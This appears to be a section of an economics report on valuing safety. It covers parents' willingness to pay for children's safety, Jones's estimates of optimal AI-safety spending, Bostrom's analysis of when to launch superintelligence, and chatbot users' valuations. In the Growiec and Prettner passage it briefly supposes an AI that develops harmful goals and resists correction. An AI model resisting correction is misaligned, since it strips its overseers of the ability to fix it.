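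Age checks affect adults too, because a company that wants to identify children has to check everyone. A parent might have to upload an identity document before using a chatbot for work. In a May and June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 78% of American adults supported requiring social media users to verify their age. Support may be weaker for AI. In research by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, six in ten adults wanted age checks for social media and gaming, but just over half wanted them for AI services and chatbots (Vilcarino, 2026, *'Not Meant for Children'*). Common Sense Media's release, *Adults Overwhelmingly Believe Children Need Age-Based Online Protections*, adds that 35% were concerned about privacy and data security in age checks.

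Support for age checks was much lower when a survey offered an alternative. In that survey, 55% chose parental controls and monitoring tools as the best way to keep minors safe online, and only one in five chose age-verification laws, according to Fortune (2026). Parental controls take effort, but each family can decide how strict to be, and they don't affect adults without children.

In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey in the European Union, support for age verification on AI was 18 points higher among parents than among young people, according to the Lisbon Council (2026).

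## What parents pay for a child's safety

Economists have asked parents how much they would pay to make a child safer from everyday dangers such as pesticides and traffic, because a government that weighs a safety rule against its cost has to decide what the protection is worth. In 2007 two risk researchers from Harvard University, James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger, asked Americans to put a price on their own safety, another adult's and a child's. On average, people said they would pay almost twice as much for their child's safety as for their own. The polls about children and AI did not ask parents how much they would pay.

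### Safer food for one person at a time

Hammitt and Haninger needed a danger that could threaten one member of a household and spare the rest. Air and tap water would not do, because everyone at home shares them. They chose pesticide residues on food, since a child may eat grapes that her parents never touch. EPA's *Morbidity and Mortality* (2006), the proceedings of a workshop that the US Environmental Protection Agency sponsored, contains their design:

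1. Respondents read about a fatal disease that people could get from pesticide on apples, grapes or lettuce.
2. They looked at a picture that stood for 10,000 apples, with the share of unsafe apples in red.
3. They said whether they would buy a safer brand, from a programme that the government monitored, at a stated extra cost per year.
4. If they said yes, the researchers doubled the price and asked again. If they said no, the researchers halved it.

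Someone who would pay $500 but not $1,000 values the safer food at somewhere between the two, and thousands of such answers are enough to estimate an average. Respondents who lived with both a child and another adult answered about food for themselves, for one child and for one other adult, in random order. The researchers told everyone that the safer food was no better for wildlife or the environment than ordinary food, so that nobody would pay extra for those benefits.

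*Valuing Reductions in Fatal Risks to Children* (Raich, Baxter and colleagues, 2018), a review for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), describes the final survey, which covered a nationally representative sample of 2,018 adults, including 967 parents of children aged 2 to 18. The safer food cut the yearly risk of death by 1 or 2 in 10,000, and the first price ranged from $10 to $5,000 a year.

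The answers implied a value of a statistical life of $12 million to $15 million for children and $6 million to $10 million for adults. At $12 million, a parent would pay $1,200 a year to cut a child's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Hammitt and Haninger estimated that people would pay 1.8 times as much for their own child as for themselves, and 1.2 times as much for another adult in the household, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

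People were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a child's safety as for their own, but only about 1.6 times as much as for another adult's. There is little sign that they would pay more for a partner or an ageing parent than for themselves. The "other adult" could be a wife, a father or a grown-up son, so the average might not show a strong preference for one of them.

The ratio may understate how much children matter to their parents, because parents protect themselves partly for their children's sake. *The effect of children on adult demands for health-risk reductions* found that younger parents would pay more than younger adults without children to reduce risks to their own health, perhaps because they worry about who would bring up their children if they died.

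Lanelle Wiggins of the EPA, who commented on the design at the workshop, doubted that respondents could imagine a food that protected only one person, because families share most of what they buy. If some parents pictured the whole family eating the safer apples, they would have given similar answers for themselves and for the child, which would also make the ratio too low.

Hypothetical bias could have the opposite effect if parents exaggerate what they would pay more for a child than for themselves.

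### Whether people paid for the size of the risk

Many earlier surveys were unreliable because the amount people offered to pay varied too little with the size of the risk reduction, a problem called scope insensitivity. Hammitt and a colleague examined 14 such surveys from 1980 to 1998. In 11 of them, people offered more for a larger reduction in risk, but in none was the increase proportional to the reduction.

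Hammitt and Haninger used the red and white apples because small probabilities are hard to picture. In an earlier survey about car accidents, people who saw a field of 25,000 dots offered to pay roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk. People who saw no picture did not reliably offer more for the larger reduction.

The food survey tested for the problem by varying the size of the risk reduction. A parent who would pay $1,200 to reduce a child's risk by 1 in 10,000 should pay about $2,400 to reduce it by 2 in 10,000. Respondents nearly doubled their offers, which happened in only two of the seven surveys of fatal risks to children and adults that Raich and colleagues examined.

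This is good evidence that people understood the question. But it covers only the difference between 1 and 2 in 10,000, and does not show that their answers would stay proportional for a risk of 1 in 100.

### Other surveys and real purchases

Raich and colleagues considered four publications strong enough to rely on. The table shows how many times as much people would pay for a child's safety as for their own.

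| Place and year of survey | People surveyed | Danger | Child compared with self |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007 | 2,018 adults | Pesticide on food, car crashes | 1.8 |
| France, 2012 | 1,000 adults | Pesticide on food | 3.0 |
| Milan, 2008 | 1,906 parents | Respiratory illness, cancer, road accidents | 1.2 |
| Hattiesburg, Mississippi, 2002 | 610 parents | Skin cancer | 1.6 or 2.9 |

The Milan difference could be due to chance. The higher figure for Mississippi takes into account that sun lotion used today prevents cancer only years later. The French survey was a translation of the American one, and its ratio comes mainly from respondents whose answers made economic sense (for example, they did not offer more than their income). A conventional analysis of the French answers gives a ratio of 2.5.

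*Valuing children's fatality risk reductions* (Robinson, Raich and colleagues, 2019), a later review by some of the same researchers, found ratios from 0.6 to 2.9, most of them above 1.5. Some of the studies suggest that the gap narrows as the child grows up, but others do not. In *Willingness to pay for improving fatality risks and asthma symptoms*, the value peaked at $14.1 million for a four-year-old and fell to $3.7 million for a 30-year-old. The fall may partly reflect differences between the two groups, because the figures for children came from parents of children with asthma in nine states, and those for adults came from the general population of Kentucky.

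Averages can also hide how much parents differ. Researchers asked parents in Orlando, Florida, about vaccines against leukaemia. The mean value parents placed on reducing a child's risk of death was $1,659, but the median was $32, because a few parents would pay far more than the rest.

Real purchases give less support for the doubling. A study of bicycle helmets inferred the value of safety from what Americans paid for helmets in the 1990s and how much the helmets reduced the risk of death. The value was higher for adults than for children if the study assumed that every helmet lasted four years, but higher for children if it assumed that children's helmets lasted two years and adults' lasted eight.

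The assumption matters because the researchers divided the price by the years of use. A $40 helmet costs $10 a year if it lasts four years, $20 if it lasts two and $5 if it lasts eight. Halving the lifespan of a child's helmet and doubling that of an adult's therefore makes the child's value about four times higher relative to the adult's. The researchers also ignored the discomfort of wearing a helmet, and nobody knows whether buyers had any idea how much protection it gave.

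A study of car purchases from 1995 to 1997 had a similar weakness. It found that people valued children's and adults' safety equally, assuming that a 1% higher income makes people willing to pay 0.65% more for safety. If the true figure is higher, the value for children is greater than for adults, and if it is lower, the reverse is true. The paper calls its analysis preliminary. The two studies neither refute the surveys nor confirm that parents who say they would pay double actually do.

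The value placed on a child's life relative to an adult's can decide whether a safety rule passes. In *Is a Child's Life Twice as Valuable as an Adult's?*, Kniesner criticises the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for how it valued children's lives in a proposed standard for window-blind cords, which kill about nine people a year. At the $8.7 million per life the commission used in 2018, preventing all nine deaths would be worth $78 million a year. Doubling the value raises this to $157 million, so a standard costing $100 million a year would fail at the lower value and pass at the higher one. Kniesner argues that an agency can make its policies look better by changing the rules for judging them. Robinson and colleagues are more cautious and recommend that analysts check whether a higher value for children would change their conclusion.

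### When concern for someone else adds to the total

A mother's concern for her son should not always be counted among a safety rule's benefits. Suppose a rule requiring better brakes would add $400 to the price of the motorbike that Dan, who is 25, wants to buy. The extra safety is worth $300 to him, so the rule would leave him $100 worse off. His mother, Ruth, would pay $150 to make him that much safer if it cost him nothing.

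If Ruth cares about Dan's welfare as a whole, she may count each dollar he gains or loses as 50 cents of her own. Her $150 is then half of the $300 the brakes are worth to him, but she must also count half of the $400 he has to pay. If she cares only about his safety, she ignores what he pays.

| | Ruth cares about Dan's overall welfare | Ruth cares only about Dan's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dan's extra safety, to Dan | +$300 | +$300 |
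| Price of the brakes, to Dan | −$400 | −$400 |
| Dan's extra safety, to Ruth | +$150 | +$150 |
| Price of the brakes, to Ruth | −$200 | $0 |
| Total | −$150 | +$50 |

When Ruth cares about Dan's overall welfare, her concern can increase a gain or a loss, but it cannot turn one into the other. If the brakes cost $200 instead, Dan would gain $100 and Ruth $50. The economist Theodore Bergstrom made this argument in 1982 in *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?*, and it is one reason government analysts usually leave altruism out of their calculations. An analyst who added Ruth's $150 to Dan's $300 but forgot her concern about what he would pay would approve a rule that made both of them worse off.

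When Ruth cares only about Dan's safety, her $150 does count. She could pay $125 and Dan the remaining $275, and each would be $25 better off. Economists call this paternalistic altruism, because Ruth gives Dan's safety more weight relative to his money than he does.

Most people probably fall between these extremes. In 1991 and 1992, the economist Michael Jones-Lee worked out how to adjust the value of a statistical life for them. Long explains in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life* that the adjustment depends on how much of their own money people would give up for other people's survival, and how much for other people's wealth. The value should rise if they care more about others' survival than others' wealth, and fall if they care less.

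Concern for wealth can even make a rule fail that would otherwise pass. Suppose the brakes cost $260, so Dan gains $40. If Ruth worries more about his debts than his riding, she might count his safety at 50 cents on the dollar and his money at 80 cents. She then gains $150 and loses $208, for a net loss of $58. Adding Dan's $40 gain leaves a total loss of $18.

Ruth would tell researchers that she would pay $150 for brakes that make Dan safer, whether she cares about his overall welfare or only his safety. To find out which, they would also have to ask whether she would still want the brakes if Dan had to pay for them.

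When Dan is five, he has no income and cannot judge the risk, so what his mother would pay stands in for his own valuation rather than adding to it. She also pays the bill, so she has already weighed his safety against everything else she could buy for him. If she spends $1,200 a year on safer food, she has $1,200 less for his education. Parents seem to make such comparisons. When researchers interviewed 35 couples about a hypothetical discovery of high lead levels in their home, most were willing to trade effectiveness against cost.

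Other people's concern for the five-year-old, such as a grandmother's or a stranger's, can be substantial, and it raises the same question as Ruth's concern for her adult son. In a 1980s survey about insecticide injuries in North Carolina, 79% of respondents said they would contribute to a programme that protected children elsewhere in the state, and 57% to one that protected adults. Average contributions were $11.53 for the children's programme and $8.75 for the adults', a ratio of 1.3. The injuries were not fatal and may have differed between the two programmes, but the result suggests that people's concern for children extends beyond their own families.

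### Why people bid less for a programme that protects everyone

A public safety programme should be worth at least as much to a family as a private device that gives it the same protection, because the programme also protects other people. *Private and public willingness to pay for safety* (Andersson, Levivier and Lindberg, 2019) uses this prediction to check whether survey answers are valid.

*Willingness to Pay for Private and Public Safety* (Svensson and Vredin, 2007) reports that studies had almost always found that people would pay less for public than for private reductions in risk. Indifference to others is an unlikely explanation, since a selfish person would pay the same for the same reduction in their own risk, whether public or private. Andersson and Lindberg (2009) also found evidence against pure selfishness when they asked separate groups about road-safety devices for themselves,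 their children, their household, their relatives and the public.

One possible explanation is that people do not want to force others to pay. Suppose a road barrier is worth $100 to Maria's household and would cost every household $80 in tax. If she thinks it is worth only $50 to most of her neighbours, she may oppose it because each of them would lose $30. She would then seem less willing to pay for safety than when asked about an airbag, although she opposed the barrier out of concern for her neighbours.

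People may also doubt that a government would spend the money well, or expect others to pay for the programme even if they don't contribute. Svensson and Vredin found that respondents' age and attitudes explained part of the gap. The distrust of officials in the Maryland survey could likewise lower what people would pay for AI safety.

Part of the gap may exist only because researchers compared different things. A family can see and control an airbag, but has to trust that a new junction will make them safer. *Willingness to pay for private and public improvements of vulnerable road users' safety* (Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, 2021) compared private and public ways of protecting cyclists and pedestrians and found no significant difference in what people would pay. If that result holds more widely, people may be willing to give up as much for a public measure as for a private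 one, provided they expect both to protect them equally well.

### A danger that no family can avoid alone

Only a measure that covers everyone can protect people from an AI catastrophe. Parents would probably still place extra value on a child's safety when judging such a measure, but the dollar amounts are less likely to carry over. Hammitt and Haninger found that people would pay similar sums to avoid several kinds of cancer, other fatal diseases and car crashes, so the extra value does not seem to depend on the cause of death. These dangers are all familiar, however, and people may respond differently to one that nobody has experienced.

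The survey can also show roughly how much difference children might make to a household. Suppose that an AI rule would cut everyone's risk of death this year by 1 in 10,000. Taking the middle of Hammitt and Haninger's ranges, $8 million for an adult and $13.5 million for a child, a couple with two children might pay:

- $1,600 for the two adults, at $800 each
- $2,700 for the two children, at $1,350 each.

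The total is $4,300. It would be $3,200 if the parents valued the children's safety the same as their own. More than half of the amount the children add therefore comes from counting them at all, and the rest comes from valuing their safety above the parents' own. A survey of people's views on only their own risk would not measure either part.

This calculation assumes that the four amounts can be added together, which is doubtful when one event could kill the whole family. A mother who dies from pesticide poisoning can leave her savings to her children. If the children die with her, they can't use the savings, and she loses the comfort of knowing that they will live on. Preventing a shared catastrophe could therefore be worth more than the sum of the four amounts.

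The calculation also works only for small risks, since at the same rate the family would pay $430,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Respondents in the food survey knew exactly how much safer they would be, but nobody can tell a parent with any confidence how much a given AI rule would reduce the danger.

Paying for safer apples also doesn't show whether a parent cares about a child's overall welfare or only about keeping the child alive, and that difference can affect whether the parent supports slowing AI development. Suppose two mothers would each pay $1,200 a year for safer food for a son with asthma. A slowdown might protect both boys from a catastrophe but delay a better treatment for their asthma. A mother who cares about her son's overall welfare has to count the years he would spend waiting for the treatment and may oppose the slowdown, while one who cares only about his survival may support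 it.

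## Charles Jones's estimates of what AI safety is worth

US government agencies routinely value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, builds on this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) to estimate how much the United States should spend on protection from an AI catastrophe.

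The $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so it makes sense to spread the payments out. Jones suggests that 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years.

Jones did not ask anyone whether they would pay this. He extended a value that comes from choices about much smaller risks.

### The spending formula

Even if removing the danger is worth $100,000 to someone, she should not spend that much on measures that achieve little. Jones therefore imagines an average person who divides her income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. She has found the best division when another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much to her as another dollar of consumption. From this condition Jones derives a formula:

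s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, so the left side compares safety spending with consumption. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01.
- Risk is the chance of extinction, which he sets at 1%.
- Value of life is what a person's remaining life is worth, in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

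Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or a little under 2% of GDP.

Jones's fuller calculation includes assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's worth of GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second would cut it to 0.625%. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

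Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Danger of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Danger of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
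| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend on safety measures is lower when they work very badly, because they are poor value, and also when they work very well, because people need to buy less of them.

The baseline counts only what people alive today would lose. In the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as the present one and values each of its members twice as highly as an average living American, who has already lived about half her life. This triples what is at stake and nearly doubles the share.

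### Checking the baseline against $10 million per life

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its starting assumption that a life is worth $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even if we replace GDP per person with the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year, the cost is about $88,000.

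The mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but appears to weigh it against only one year of safety spending, although people would pay for ten. If we count all ten years of spending, the first dollar spent on safety buys only about 40 cents' worth of protection, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and his other assumptions are unchanged, the first dollar spent on safety buys about two dollars' worth of protection, and the best amount to spend is roughly 8% of GDP a year. Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is well above 1% or safety measures work better than Jones assumes.

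His simpler estimate of 5% to 10% of income a year does not have this problem. But it is an estimate of what people might pay to remove the danger entirely, and in the baseline no amount of spending can do that.

### Whether money buys safety

Jones has no data on how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk of extinction, so he picks values that seem reasonable and tries others. He reports that the best amount to spend drops to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as in his baseline, or if the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%.

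The money might also go to the wrong things. A government could pay for thousands of safety researchers and still lack a method for controlling a system smarter than they are. A company could also spend heavily on safety and lose its lead to one that spent nothing. Jones described this competitive problem to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each AI company has a reason to keep racing even though all would be better off slowing down. An agreement to slow down could reduce the danger without a large research budget, but it would delay AI's benefits, and Jones's formula leaves out that loss.

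One reply to such doubts is that large spending is justified under many different assumptions. Jones ran 10 million simulations, each with randomly chosen values:

- a danger between 0% and 2%
- a removable share between none and all of it
- between 0% and 99% of the removable part eliminated by one year's GDP
- a life worth $5 million to $15 million
- 5 to 20 years until the danger arrives.

Across the simulations, the optimal spending on AI safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the optimal spending was zero in only 13% of simulations.

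These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probability that large spending is worthwhile. He draws the effectiveness of spending evenly from 0% to 99%, which assumes that spending a year's GDP would on average eliminate about half of the removable danger. A sceptic who thinks 5% is more realistic would get many more zeros. The simulations vary the formula's inputs but not the formula itself, so they cannot reveal a mistake in how it counts the years of spending. Correcting that mistake would lower the average and produce more zeros.

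Jones doesn't claim to know the exact amount, but he told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" and that it should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In his slides from August 2025, he called a smaller amount, $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify". Even the corrected calculation supports both amounts if the danger is 5%, but it supports neither if the danger is 1% and his other baseline values are used.

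### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones points to the pandemic to show that a society might give up this much. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if the danger from AI is at least as large.

The comparison shows that a rich country can lose 4% of its income in an emergency and recover, but it does not support a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of GDP is only about $3,400 per person. If the lost income had bought protection from that risk, Americans would have paid about $1.1 million per life saved.

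Jones and two colleagues had applied the same method to Covid-19 in 2020. Assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, they found that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, seven times what the country lost. This gap is a reason not to treat the method's results as predictions of what people would accept. It doesn't prove the method wrong, because nobody offered Americans a way to avoid every death for 28% of GDP, and because Covid-19 mainly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose than the average American.

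Americans also did not choose the 4% loss as a price for safety. Some stayed at home out of fear, some because a governor closed their workplace, and others lost their income because their customers disappeared. The 1.3 million American deaths happened despite these losses, so the mortality rate measures the harm that remained, not the harm the sacrifice prevented. Jones acknowledges many limits to the analogy, including that the pandemic was fairly short and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

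### From a small risk to a large one

A person who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death might give up a holiday. Avoiding a 1% risk at the same rate would cost $100,000, and she might have to sell her house. Each further dollar is harder to give up, so the amount she would pay should rise more slowly than the risk. Jones allows for this by making each additional cut in consumption more painful than the last, but he still takes the value of life from choices about small risks.

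Surveys are little help with the larger risk of 1%, which is 50 times the largest reduction that Hammitt and Haninger tested. Because of scope insensitivity, people asked directly about a 1% risk might give a figure far below $100,000. It would be hard to tell whether they valued the protection less than Jones assumes or had failed to grasp how much larger the risk was.

Love for children makes the affordability problem worse. In a hypothetical example, a couple with two children and an income of $120,000 want to remove a 1% risk to all four of them and can spread the payments over 20 years.

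| Household | Total value | Per year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple without children | $200,000 | $10,000 | 8% |
| Couple with two children, all valued equally | $400,000 | $20,000 | 17% |
| Couple with two children, each child valued at 1.8 times an adult | $560,000 | $28,000 | 23% |

The 1.8 is Hammitt and Haninger's ratio for parents. It adds $8,000 a year to the family's figure, bringing the total to nearly three times that of a childless couple with the same income. The parents may well feel that their children's safety is worth this much but be unable to pay it, because they also need the money for the children's food, housing and education. A rule that charged every household the same amount would be too expensive for some of the people who most wanted the protection.

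Valuing children more than adults would make less difference to Jones's national calculation. If children were a fifth of the population and each were valued at 1.8 times an adult, the average value of a life would rise from $10 million to $11.6 million.

### How much risk people would accept for growth and longer lives

Jones had earlier studied the opposite trade. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. American growth has averaged about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

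The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, a common assumption, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If AI then carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but leave a one in three chance that everyone dies. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is not to run it at all.

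Economists often assume instead that well-being has an upper limit, which people approach as they get richer. They describe how quickly this happens with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. With a coefficient of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, people should run the AI for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when people start using the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, first if AI only speeds up growth and then if it also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

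| Coefficient of risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they can be weighed directly against lives lost. Someone with a comfortable home gains little from a second one but could gain a great deal from another 100 years in the first. If people gave distant years as much weight as the next one, they should accept up to a 50% risk of death to double their lifespan. Jones gives distant years less weight, which lowers the figure to about 25%. Most of the tolerance for risk in the lower two rows therefore comes from longer life, and very little comes from wealth. With a coefficient of 3, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 2.6% if the death rate stayed the same.

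The two papers are consistent. In the later one, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A person who would accept a 25% risk for another century of life should still be glad to pay to reduce that risk to 20%.

Jones assumes that AI will halve the death rate if it doesn't kill everyone. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance of that halving should accept a much smaller risk of extinction. Jones also compares using AI with never using it, whereas the current political argument is mostly about slowing it down. If people wait five years for a safer system, those who die in the meantime get none of its benefits, but the rest lose only five years of them and still get longer lives. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause and, after correcting an error in the code, found that pausing was the best choice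 in some cases.

The model also predicts that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra income is worth more to them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, however, well-off, well-educated people had the weaker preference for safety. One explanation is that Jones assumes everyone gets an equal share of the growth, whereas a warehouse worker may expect AI to take her job and make someone else rich.

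Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. He notes that many people feel the two are different, which could make them more cautious about extinction. Parents may feel this difference most strongly, because extinction would kill their children too.

### A wider range of answers

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make a similar calculation for AI that takes over important decisions from humans. In their scenarios, the economy grows 5% to 40% a year if the AI's goals match human interests, and everyone dies at once if they do not.

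With log utility, the largest risk worth taking ranges from about 5.5% to 91%. It is highest when AI brings very fast growth and people give the distant future almost as much weight as the present. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it never exceeds about 1 in 75,000, whereas Jones found 4.9% with the same coefficient.

Most of this gap comes from how the economists value being alive. Jones sets his model so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which matches the $10 million that government agencies use to value a life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that a year of life in their model is worth roughly 47,000 times a year's consumption when the coefficient is 2. People who valued life that highly would refuse to cross a road for any amount of money. The near-zero tolerance for risk therefore results from how Growiec and Prettner scale well-being, and is little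 evidence of how cautious people really are.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear later, such as an AI that starts with good goals but develops harmful ones and resists correction. They conclude that society should spend heavily on safety and, in some cases, not develop such AI at all. Their results and Jones's span such a wide range that a government could cite them to support almost any policy. The estimates are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, above all the value of extra consumption and the chance that AI lengthens lives.

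### The cost of delay for people who are old or ill

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the argument about longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building AI far smarter than humans to a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal disease. The operation might kill her, but she will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many from conditions that such an AI might cure.

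Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching the AI now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases the expected length of life as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

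which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Besides comparing launching AI now with never launching it, Bostrom calculates how long to wait while it is made safer. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, his basic formula gives a wait of a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Another year of safety work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would no longer save lives overall. If the risk started at 20%, the best wait would be about eight months.

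The 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left, which assumes that a child and a pensioner are equally likely to die next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. If the death rate stayed that low, the best wait in the first example would be about 20 years. The true answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

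Bostrom adds that giving less weight to distant years usually favours waiting, as does reluctance to gamble the years people already have, while expecting a much better life after the launch favours speed. He suggests moving quickly until such an AI exists and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers could learn most about its dangers by studying the real system. He does not recommend a particular policy, but he warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

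People who are old, ill or poor would gain the most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have less to lose by waiting. Bostrom recognises that a grandmother may prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, but points out that younger people may want AI sooner for the sake of parents and grandparents they love. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

That may be wrong, since Hammitt and Haninger's respondents would pay more to protect a child than to protect another adult. If people also care more about a child when they think about AI, love within families would favour delay on balance. How much this matters depends on how likely AI is to produce a cure in time.

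In an invented example, Anna has a healthy daughter and an elderly father, who has a 30% chance of dying within five years. Launching a powerful AI now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting five years would lower this to 6%.

| Chance of surviving both the five years and the launch | Launch now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 90% | 94% |
| Father, if AI is certain to cure him | 90% | 66% |
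| Father, if AI has a 10% chance of curing him | 66% | 66% |

If the cure is certain, the delay lowers Anna's father's chance of survival by 24 percentage points and raises her daughter's by four. Anna would have to value her daughter's survival about six times as highly as her father's to prefer waiting. If the chance of a cure is only 10%, the delay lowers her father's chance of survival by almost nothing, and she should wait. Bostrom himself notes that new treatments usually need long clinical trials, though he is referring to AI just short of the most powerful kind.

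A slowdown also doesn't have to delay every cure. In his slides, Jones mentions focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as a possible way to reduce the danger. If narrow systems could find the treatment Anna's father needs, she could support delaying more powerful AI without giving up his chance of getting it. Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough from less powerful AI could justify a much longer wait.

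### Consent and the weight of future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and many people care about that. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider question for later work. But anyone who uses his results to argue for developing AI quickly has to defend the restriction, since giving future people even modest weight could change the answer.

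Häggström, a mathematician who has written about catastrophic risks, also argues that nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population consents first. This is a strong objection to letting a few companies decide. It is a weaker argument for delay, because some people would also die as a result of a delay, and they may not have consented to it either.

He adds that most people would think it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills them in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and the polls about AI cannot show whether he is right, because they do not offer respondents longer lives in exchange for a stated risk.

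Some evidence suggests that the public takes medical benefits into account. In the CBS News poll of September 2026, hope for medical and scientific breakthroughs was one reason Americans preferred slowing AI down to stopping it. They seem to see lost cures as an argument against a permanent ban, but not against a delay. People who care about sick relatives could hold this view if they expect the delay to be short, or expect the cures to take many years anyway.

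CBS News did not say how long a slowdown would last or whose treatment it would postpone. Someone with a healthy family might accept a five-year delay, while a man whose wife has motor neurone disease, which often kills within a few years, might refuse even one year. To learn how the public weighs the two dangers, a pollster would have to state the risk from AI, the length of the delay, the chance of a cure and who the patient is.

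## What people want in return for giving up AI tools

The economic estimates put a value on safety but offer little evidence of what users would lose if governments restricted the AI tools they already have. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American chatbot users how much money they would want in return for going without chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but half of users would have accepted about $11 or less.

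### How yes-or-no answers become a curve

The study, which Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published in April 2026, draws on surveys of 1,491 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. The respondents came from Prolific, and the researchers screened out anyone who had never used generative AI. The central question worked like this:

1. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.
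2. They said whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for that sum.
3. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers, showing how the share who accept rises with the offer.

The result is a willingness to accept, meaning the smallest payment for which people would give up tools they already have. One answer isn't enough to find a person's minimum, since someone who accepts $50 might also have accepted $5. But if 56% of users accept $20 and 65% accept $50, about 9% value a month's access at between $20 and $50.

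The curve has this form:

share who accept = 1 ÷ (1 + (median ÷ offer)^b)

When the offer equals the median, the formula gives an acceptance rate of one half. The exponent b describes how quickly acceptance rises with the offer, and it is about 0.41, based on the median and mean for 2026. Acceptance rises slowly because users differ greatly in how much they value the tools.

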